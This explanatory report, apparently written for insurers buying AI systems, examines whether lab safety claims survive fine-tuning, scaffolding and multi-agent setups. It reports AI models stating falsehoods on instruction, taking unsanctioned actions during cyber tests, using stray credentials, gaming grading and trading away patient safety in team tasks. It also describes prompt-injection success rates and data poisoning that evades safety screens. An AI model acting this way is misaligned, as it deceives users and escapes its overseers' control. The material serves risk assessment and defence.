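### Listing what could go wrong

To classify a use by its consequences, a buyer needs a list of what could go wrong in that job. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a use-case risk card, which starts from a description of the job instead of the model. The card names the relevant risks and gives the evidence for each.

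Their software, developed at IBM, combines the job with one of 24 risk types to form a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice controls". It splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the software counts the risk as relevant.

The researchers tested the software on 200 real AI incidents, which they had a language model rewrite as plans for systems that had not yet failed. They also invented 120 pairs of a job and a risk that should not apply to it. When they put the question as "this is a risk", the software recognised 196 of the 200 real risks and wrongly flagged 33 of the 120 invented pairs. GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary language model, did about as well without searching for evidence. When they reversed the wording to "this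 is not a risk", the software wrongly flagged 11 pairs, compared with 55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Reversing the wording raised the number of real risks the software missed from 4 to 23, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that their software is not sensitive to the wording. An insurer that most wants to catch every real risk should use the original wording and have someone discard the false alarms.

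One risk the software missed came from Zillow, a US property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. The software found research on highly accurate house-price models and counted this as evidence against the risk. A company buying an AI model can make the same mistake with a good benchmark score, which shows that the model often works but not what the company would lose when it fails. The software also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to leave out a risk, so it could miss a danger that nobody has studied. The researchers leave people to judge which harms matter, and the insurer would still have to decide what limits to set.

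### What limits cost and where they fail

Limits can remove much of an agent's value. Suppose an insurer's staff spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month, at $60 an hour. An agent that handled every claim alone would save $100,000 a month. If a person took four minutes to approve each payment, the saving would fall to $60,000. If only claims above $200, a fifth of the total, needed approval, the insurer would save $92,000, so a well-chosen threshold preserves most of the value.

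Some jobs have no convenient threshold. An agent that repairs servers at night is of little use if it has to wake an engineer before each command. The company could let it work freely on a copy of the system, or limit it to reversible changes. Caution can also hurt customers, such as a family waiting for approval of emergency money after a flood. This is a good reason to reserve strict limits for serious harms. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses.

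Human approval is a weaker control than it appears. Morrison Foerster distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. An employee who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If 0.5% are wrong, the employee sees only two bad payments a day and may soon approve them all by habit. With a human on the loop, an agent can make hundreds of payments before anyone reacts.

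The insurer can make human approval more reliable by asking for it less often and giving reviewers better evidence. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't tell that it leaves out a policy exclusion, so the screen should show the policy too. The insurer can also keep testing reviewers after launch by planting wrong recommendations. If reviewers catch fewer of them, it should lower the payment limit until they improve. Automatic daily limits protect against failures that happen too quickly for people to stop.

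Permissions also tend to grow. After six good months, the claims department might ask to raise the agent's limit from $200 to $500, and later to $1,000. However reasonable each request looks, the agent's record covers only small payments, which attract less determined fraud. The insurer could make every permission expire after a year and assess any increase as a new use. Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. American Banker asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

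A limit on each action can miss harm that accumulates. An agent does little damage by wrongly rejecting one $150 claim, but it can wrongly reject thousands from customers who write in Tamil, and do a great deal of damage, without breaking its payment limit. Low-risk uses can also fail together if 40 departments depend on the same model and an update makes it worse. The insurer therefore has to monitor results across customers and departments, as well as individual actions.

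The hardest objection is that ranking harms requires some belief about how the model behaves. The insurer puts the drafting assistant in a low-harm class because it only drafts. But if the assistant might use a stray password or file, as Claude models sometimes did in Anthropic's sandbox test, it can do much more than draft. The insurer also can't prepare for every possible failure, so it has to dismiss some as far-fetched, and its reason may well be a claim in the lab's system card.

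Supporters of limits can reply that the buyer doesn't need to trust the model very much if other software enforces the limits. The insurer's engineers can check whether the assistant's computer has access to the payment system and remove passwords it doesn't need. If a claim in the card proves false, the limits still restrict the loss. This reply is convincing for payments and data access, but less so for advice. No permission setting stops an assistant from giving an employee a plausible but wrong reading of a policy, so the insurer still needs to know how often that happens.

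### Where the three views part

The three views mostly agree about a tool that tidies meeting minutes. For the claims agent, much depends on whether the lab's results still apply after an integrator has fine-tuned the model, added tools and instructions, and used it on unfamiliar documents. If they do, repeating the lab's tests is mostly a waste of money. If the changes affect the model's behaviour in ways the card doesn't show, the insurer has to test the finished product.

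The insurer's own $30,000 test is worth much less if a model update can invalidate a good result without warning. Limits that other software enforces should still hold after an update, provided that the update adds no new permissions.

Supporters of each view also tend to have different failures in mind. Tests are good at finding frequent mistakes, and a contract can help with losses that money can repair, if the supplier will accept liability. Neither protects much against a rare leak of medical records. Limits do, but only where the buyer can separate what the model recommends from what the system can do.

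Finally, the views differ on who should bear the harm from a wrong decision. Strict limits reduce the insurer's savings every month, while loose ones may mostly hurt customers whose claims the agent wrongly rejects. An insurer that counts only its own losses will probably choose looser limits than those customers would.

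## Which claims survive fine-tuning

Suppose the integrator that sells the insurer its claims assistant wants to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a customer's own data. The integrator would use the insurer's 20,000 past claims and the letters its staff wrote, so that the assistant writes similar letters. Nobody intends to change how the model responds to a fraudster, or whether it admits that it doesn't know something. But the lab tested those behaviours before the fine-tuning, so its system card describes a model that the insurer will no longer be using.

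### Why claims letters can change refusals

A lab first trains a model on a vast amount of text, then trains it further to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. This later training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, rather than producing a separate list of rules. When a customer fine-tunes the model, those weights are adjusted again to make the customer's example answers more likely, and that goal does not reward the model for keeping its refusals.

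Many companies fine-tune with a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and trains a small addition, Δ*W*. The addition may have less than 1% as many parameters as the model. LoRA is less safe than it sounds because the tuned model uses *W* + Δ*W* for every request, including those unrelated to insurance.

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites two explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The other is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model's refusals depend on starting with "I can't", training it on thousands of letters that start by answering the question could make it refuse less reliably.

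In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can make it answer harmful ones too. An integrator might reasonably do such training if, for example, the original model refuses to explain how to "kill" a pending claim because the word sounds violent. The researchers designed their data to produce a strong effect in three small models, and ordinary harmless data caused only a modest loss of safety. An integrator that fine-tunes a model specifically to stop unnecessary refusals should still test for this effect.

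### How much refusals weaken

Researchers have known about the problem since companies first got easy access to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that common, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes later work in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to do the most damage. Insurance claims files are full of lists and figures, so an insurer can't assume they are safe to fine-tune on just because their content is harmless.

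The most recent evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese medical conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and a medical model built from it scored 4.50. The drop was larger for a 32-billion-parameter pair. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard LoRA training on harmless medical exam questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it was built from. Three other families were less safe, and in a fifth the result depended on the model's size.

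In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models in each of three fields, using one recipe, and compared each result with the original model. This avoids a problem with comparing published medical models, where the effect of the medical data is hard to separate from everything else the developers did. Each combination of model and field was run three times, changing only the random seed. After each run, Paramkusham gave the model 200 harmful requests and counted how many it didn't refuse. The truthfulness scores below come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods.

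| Training data | Gemma-2 2B: harmful requests not refused | Gemma-2 2B: truthfulness | Llama 3.2 1B: harmful requests not refused | Llama 3.2 1B: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 53.1% | 8.5% | 43.4% |
| Healthcare | 11.8% | 46.2% | 13.3% | 40.8% |
| Legal | 2.2% | 52.3% | 10.2% | 45.6% |
| Finance | 4.3% | 47.5% | 11.2% | 45.6% |

The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not make it refuse fewer. For the other two, the share of harmful requests not refused rose by a modest 3.3 percentage points on average, including additional runs in which Paramkusham added misleading statements to the training data. But for Gemma, that share rose nearly eightfold after healthcare training. Legal training barely affected Gemma and made Llama slightly more truthful. A buyer who knew only that an integrator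 had fine-tuned "a small model on professional data" could not have predicted these results.

Paramkusham's software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but it missed those that Llama wrote with a curly apostrophe. As a result, an early version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse about 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is 10.2%. The method can also count a useless answer as a failure to refuse. An insurer that scores its own tests automatically should have someone read a sample of the answers.

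### What it costs to preserve safety

Developers can try to protect refusals during fine-tuning, but this can weaken them instead. Paramkusham tested three methods, and none made the two safety-trained models refuse more.

The worst method, which mixed supposedly safe conversations into the training data, increased the share of harmful requests that models did not refuse by an average of 9.6 percentage points. This was probably because most of the conversations showed an assistant helping rather than refusing. Training Gemma on similar conversations alone raised its share from 1.5% to 24.5%. Results also varied between runs. In three runs on the same financial data, Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests. An insurer should therefore approve a particular trained model rather than a training procedure, because repeating the procedure could produce a much worse model.

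A second method, which trained the model to prefer better answers, changed almost nothing because the model barely learned from it. The third added a separately trained safety adapter to the finished model. It left refusals nearly unchanged but lowered Gemma's truthfulness by another 3.8 points.

Other methods look better in their developers' own tests. *RefusalGuard* kept refusals much closer to those of the original model, though the model did slightly worse at its new task. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow a written safety policy. In finance, the model answered 99.94% of harmless requests before training, 85.63% after conventional safety training and 99.32% after training with the new method. For every 10,000 harmless customer questions, a financial adviser would see about 1,440 refusals with conventional training and 70 with the new method. Because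 developers choose the tests for their own methods, an integrator should repeat the measurement on its own model, counting both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse harmful requests.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in ways that a refusal test would miss. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

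In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes what happened when they varied the training data. Secure code produced no misalignment, and insecure code produced effectively none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, as well as on the code itself. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so an integrator that tested only refusals would probably have approved it.

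Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect in small models, of only 0.5 billion parameters, using other narrowly harmful datasets. For the insurer, the worrying case would be old letters in which staff gave customers misleading reasons for rejecting valid claims, because such letters resemble the insecure code more than the secure code. Nobody knows how many of these letters it would take to affect a model trained on an otherwise sound collection, since the best-known experiments used data chosen to be bad.

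Researchers still disagree about how to measure the misalignment that fine-tuning can cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on the data, the model and the training method, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. Some apparent misalignment is only a loss of ability. The paper recommends comparing each model with one trained on matching harmless data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that earlier studies rarely examined whether a misaligned model can recover. An insurer that finds broad misconduct in a fine-tuned model should go back to the original model, because more training may not fix the tuned one.

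### The limits of screening the data

Screening out bad examples before training is worth doing, since it can catch customers' personal details and plainly wrong advice. But an integrator can't rely on it to avoid these problems, because two recent experiments show that data can pass a screen and still produce a misaligned model.

In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts. Because this was a deliberate attack with many tries, it is poor evidence about fine-tuning on an insurer's ordinary letters. The result is more relevant to a company that buys training data or has another model write it.

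*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that testing a suspicious dataset on its own can also mislead. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, each with an instruction that encouraged this. The model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When the researchers mixed such examples with clean ones, so that a fifth of the data was bad, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction didn't change.

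The researchers think the clean examples supply a contrast. If every example contains the same task and the same cue, the model can't learn which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the cue teach it to misbehave when the cue appears. In a harmless version of the experiment, the poisoned data alone never made the model answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72% of the time when the cue was present and never when it was absent.

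An integrator that combines data from several suppliers should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture, even if each part looked harmless. But a test that doesn't include the cue will find nothing. Knowing who wrote the training data and limiting what the assistant can do are better protections. The experiments used small models, and a customer attacking the insurer this way would have to get many examples into the insurer's training data.

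### Which models companies can fine-tune

Few of these results come from current frontier models, partly because companies often can't fine-tune them. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) describes tuning GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through OpenAI's and Google's services, but OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will work until OpenAI retires their base models.

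No public study seems to measure the safety of a current frontier model before and after ordinary business fine-tuning. Evidence from small open-weight models is still useful because businesses are increasingly tuning those models. Microsoft offers fine-tuning for several of them, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service for training models on a company's own data.

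Some companies have reported that fine-tuning has side effects on ordinary work. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software. The company first tried light fine-tuning of commercial models, which improved the tasks it trained for but made other abilities worse. It then trained an open-weight Qwen model much more heavily, with tests designed to detect whether the model got worse at other things as it improved at law. The effort cost about $40 million over two years, and the resulting model handles only 5 to 10% of the requests in the company's legal assistant. An insurer with 20,000 letters won't build anything similar, but it can also test abilities it didn't train.

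The loss of refusals matters less for some products. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a small model that Airbnb tuned to score whether content breaks its pricing rules. The software uses only the score, so a user can't get the model to write anything dangerous. Airbnb still has to know how often the score is wrong.

Integrators can also start from a model that someone else has already tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations reuse such models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. Some of the models it examined had their refusals deliberately removed. Already tuned models often come with little documentation, so the insurer should ask for a list of every model the product was built from, and for test results on the last one.

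### What carries over for each type of claim

Some of the lab's claims depend on filters rather than the model's weights. These filters are separate software that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the customer. *SafeGPT* (2026) describes a system for businesses that does both and sends answers the software can't repair to a human reviewer. Fine-tuning the model leaves these filters unchanged, but they protect the insurer only if the tuned model still runs behind them. An integrator that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers gets none of the filters that the developer uses in its own app.

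| Type of claim | After fine-tuning | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Probably carries over if the data is ordinary business text; measure again after training on specialist biology or security data | Weak, because few studies of business fine-tuning measure it |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Often weakens, by anything from almost nothing to a large amount; measure again | Strong that it can happen, but mostly from small open-weight models |
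| Resistance to prompt injection | Measure again | Weak, because the studies above tested direct requests, not hidden instructions |
| The model's own conduct | Can change badly if the data contains harmful examples; measure again | Strong for deliberately harmful data, weak for ordinary business data |
| Reliability | Usually improves on the trained task and may worsen on others; measure again | Moderate, with results that differ by model and field |
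| Safeguards and company process | Carries over if the same filters, access rules and staff still cover the tuned model | Follows from how the product works; confirm with the integrator |

A lab may report that a model could help with a known weapon but refuses to. Fine-tuning on claims letters is unlikely to teach the model more biology, but it may make the model less likely to refuse. A claim that the model *cannot* do something is therefore safer to carry over than a claim that it *does not*.

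Labs don't know how well their own training lasts either. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains from its experiments with automated alignment training persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

### Comparing the model before and after

The most useful check is to run the same test cases on the original and tuned models, with the same instructions, software and settings, and compare the answers case by case. The integrator has both models, so it should run this check and give the insurer the results and a sample of the answers.

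Overall failure rates may not show what changed. Suppose the original model fails 40 of 1,000 cases and the tuned model fails 55. If the two models were tested on different sets of cases, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. But if they were tested on the same cases, the integrator can see that the tuned model fixed 10 of the old failures and added 25 new ones. If fine-tuning had no real effect, each of these 35 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. The chance of 25 or more being new failures would be less than 1%, so the decline is probably real.

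The 25 new failures are also the ones worth reading. If 15 of them involve water damage, the training letters may contain an outdated flood policy, which the integrator can correct. If the failures are scattered across unrelated subjects, the integrator may have trained for too long, and a lighter round of training might keep more of the original behaviour.

The test set has to go beyond the job that the integrator trained for. Along with ordinary claims and difficult ones, such as those with hidden instructions or missing facts, it should include:

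- harmful requests the assistant might really get, such as a request to help invent receipts
- harmless requests that sound alarming, to catch unnecessary refusals
- general questions unrelated to insurance, where broad misconduct would show up

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the integrator should run each case several times on both models. Otherwise it may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the training. It should also run the harmful requests with the filters on and off. If the tuned model fails far more often only when the filters are off, the product may still be acceptable, but the insurer now depends on the filters much more than before. Because training runs can differ so much, the integrator has to repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the model, even on nearly the same data.

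### When a company becomes the provider under EU law

A company that changes a model may also take on legal duties that its supplier used to have. The EU AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems and general-purpose models, and the amount of fine-tuning matters mainly under the rules for models.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one, substantially modify one that stays high-risk, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third way requires no training, so the insurer could become the provider by buying a general office assistant and using it to price life insurance, which is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. Fine-tuning the same assistant on 20,000 letters and using it to answer car insurance questions would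 not make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system.

Substantial modification is harder to judge. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer adds staff performance data and video analysis and uses the system for promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the system each year on new applications, it is less clear whether that counts, even though the retraining could change how the system treats different groups. Much depends on whether the original provider planned for such changes in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

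The new provider can ask the old one for help. Amendments that Cooley, a law firm, dates to July 27, 2026, spell out what the original provider must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. That is much more than a deployer can normally demand. But the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should look for such a sentence before planning a high-risk use. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules for high-risk systems built into products start on August 2, 2028, eight months after those for the purposes on the Act's list.

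The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, such as the changes it made and the new data it used. The guidelines behind this rule are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

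Almost no business fine-tuning uses close to a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For a given model, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, measured in tokens (pieces of words). If a lab trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. If the insurer's 20,000 claims average 2,000 tokens and the integrator trains on them three times, the total is 120 million tokens, or about 1/40,000 of the threshold. Even the 200 billion tokens that Thomson Reuters used would be 1/25 of the threshold.

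The integrator still has duties for the product it sells. For example, a company that offers a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of that AI system even if it has hardly changed the model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to a model a company keeps for its own use.

The high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it leaves a gap in what buyers are told. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it isn't always clear who is responsible for compliance after a modification. The lab's documentation describes the original model, and an integrator below the threshold doesn't have to document its modified model. Unless the product is high-risk, the insurer may get no description of how the tuned model behaves. It can close that gap with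 a contract that requires the integrator to supply the before-and-after results with every new version.

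## Which claims survive added tools, instructions and other agents

An integrator builds a scaffold around a model, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and other software that turn the model into a working product. The integrator can therefore sell the insurer something the lab never tested, even without changing the model's weights. Some of the lab's results barely change inside a scaffold, while others change so much that the original number is useless to a buyer.

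### What a scaffold changes

In a simple chat test, the model answers a question and someone grades the answer. A claims agent works in a loop. The integrator's software combines its own instructions, the customer's email, extracts from the policy and notes from earlier cases into one text. The model replies with words or a request to use a tool, such as the payment system. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. By the twentieth step, the model may be reading thousands of words that look nothing like the lab's test.

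The integrator's instructions alone can affect honesty. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state things it knows are false, when it judges the harm to be low. If an integrator tells the assistant to reassure customers that their claims are on schedule, the assistant could say so even when it knows the claims are late. Emails and retrieved documents add text from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. Memory can carry a mistake from one claim into the next.

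Tools let a model act as well as write, and a test of its chat answers cannot reveal those actions. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

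Long tasks also give small errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never corrects itself, about 14% of its 30-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. Agents do catch some of their own mistakes, so the real figure could be lower, but a test of single answers doesn't measure how many they catch.

### Refusing in chat and refusing as an agent

A refusal rate measured in chat counts replies such as "I can't help with that". An agent might write the same sentence after already sending the email or changing the file. The scaffold, the software that runs the agent, may also split a job so that no single step looks harmful. For example, a model that would refuse to invent a receipt might fill in a date and an amount if the scaffold shows it only those fields.

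In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues published AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for agents, and found that leading models carried out many of them even when no one tried to trick them. The same year, Kumar and colleagues gave models a web browser and found that they attempted harmful tasks they refused in chat. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63.

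Those models are now obsolete, and some labs test agents separately. A model that does worse in conversation doesn't always do worse as an agent. Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests in conversation somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as they did. For someone buying an agent, the coding and computer-use results are the better starting point.

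### One model in four configurations

To isolate the effect of a scaffold, a researcher has to give the same model the same questions with and without it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) did this with six models from early 2026 and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether the models refused the right requests.

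| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy can revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

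The average effects of the first two scaffolds fell within two percentage points, the margin Gringras had chosen in advance for treating configurations as equivalent. The critic even raised the truthfulness score from 83.5% to 87.6%. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that every scaffold makes a model less safe.

Map-reduce did worse, probably in large part because most of the questions were multiple choice and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options before passing the parts on. An integrator's software could cause a similar problem by leaving an exclusion out of a policy summary. Part of the drop may also reflect how the test measures safety. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked matched questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the score on bias from 94.3% to 99.2% and the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3%, though the two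 formats also needed different scoring methods.

The averages hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained almost a point. Opus led Llama by 18.2 points when both answered directly, but by only 1.8 with map-reduce. A company that paid more for Opus because of its safety scores could lose most of that advantage if its integrator chose map-reduce.

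The reassuring results for ReAct and the critic apply to the models' answers rather than to actions they might take. The only tools were a calculator, a search of the question's text and a scratchpad, and Gringras left out document retrieval to keep the comparison clean. The study therefore can't show whether an agent with access to a payment system would stay within its permissions.

Scaffolds can also change which model looks most capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks are under different scaffolds, with higher scores meaning more similar rankings. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The browsing estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. An insurer choosing between two models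 for web work should still compare them inside the integrator's product, because the lab's ranking may not hold there.

### The lab's app and its programming interface

Integrators usually use a model through the lab's API, without the safety instructions that improved Mythos 5.1's answers on claude.ai. Anthropic found that Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API with no system prompt, in both single requests and longer conversations.

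Labs can also fix a weakness in the app before they fix it in the model. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it addressed some safety problems largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt, while it worked on training future models to avoid them. A company that used the API with its own instructions would not have received that fix. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, Anthropic recommends that developers who build on the API add similar safeguards themselves.

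Copying the app's safety instructions may not be enough, because they were not written for insurance. An instruction to be careful with medical topics, for example, could make a claims assistant reluctant to discuss a customer's injuries. The integrator can check for this by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the instructions.

### Prompt injection rates

An insurer's claims agent reads emails from strangers all day, so the insurer needs to know how well the model resists indirect injection, in which hostile instructions arrive in material the model reads. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rate on indirect injections was therefore 2.87%, almost 300 times the 0.01% rate on direct ones.

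The table shows rates that Anthropic reports in its cards for several settings, as given by the blog SuperAlign, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding with restricted tools, with or without safeguards | 200 | 0% | SuperAlign |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | SuperAlign |
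| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | SuperAlign |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | SuperAlign |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing, across 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |
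| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The setting can matter more than the model, so the insurer can't use a result from coding tasks to judge an agent that operates its old claims system through the screen.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

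1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack email independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the lab cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but the attacker can bring it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails. Since emails cost almost nothing to send, a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection.

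Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, with a 17.8% success rate per attempt, it predicts a 98% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The published rate was only 78.6%, even with 200 attempts. This is probably because attacks often worked in some scenarios and never worked in others, however many times the testers tried.

The formula can also underestimate the danger. Attackers learn from their failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. An attack that works on one company may also work on others that use the same model and scaffold. But repeated attempts also give the insurer more chances to notice and block the sender.

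These complications make it important to know exactly what a published rate measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model resisted all 200 attempts in more than 99% of scenarios. An insurer should ask which it is before comparing the rate with any other.

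The two 200-attempt rates for computer use, 78.6% and 57.1%, equal 11/14 and 8/14, so Anthropic may have used as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards changed the total by only three scenarios, too few to measure their benefit well. Opus 5's zero failures in 129 browsing scenarios would support an upper limit of about 2.3% on its failure rate only if the scenarios were typical of real attacks, which is unlikely.

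The lowest attack success rates usually depend on several defences together. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that the success rate of injection attacks on Opus 5 is about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. An integrator that uses the model without the detectors or Auto Mode can't claim that result.

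A stronger model may not make up for a weak scaffold. VentureBeat describes a test in which PromptArmor, a security firm, used a malicious file to make Anthropic's Cowork app send out private data. The attack worked when the app ran on Claude Haiku, a small model, and when it ran on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

The insurer can't retrain the model, but it can reduce the number of attempted attacks by limiting how many messages the agent receives from one sender and sending that sender's emails to staff after the first suspicious one. Some attacks may still succeed, so the insurer also needs the limits on payments and data access described earlier.

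### Teams of agents

Integrators increasingly divide work among several agents. One might read the customer's email, another check the policy and a third prepare the payment. Each could behave well alone and still proceed as if another agent had checked for fraud.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. The agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both goals on the test data, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

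Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, writing a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A buyer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or from one good result.

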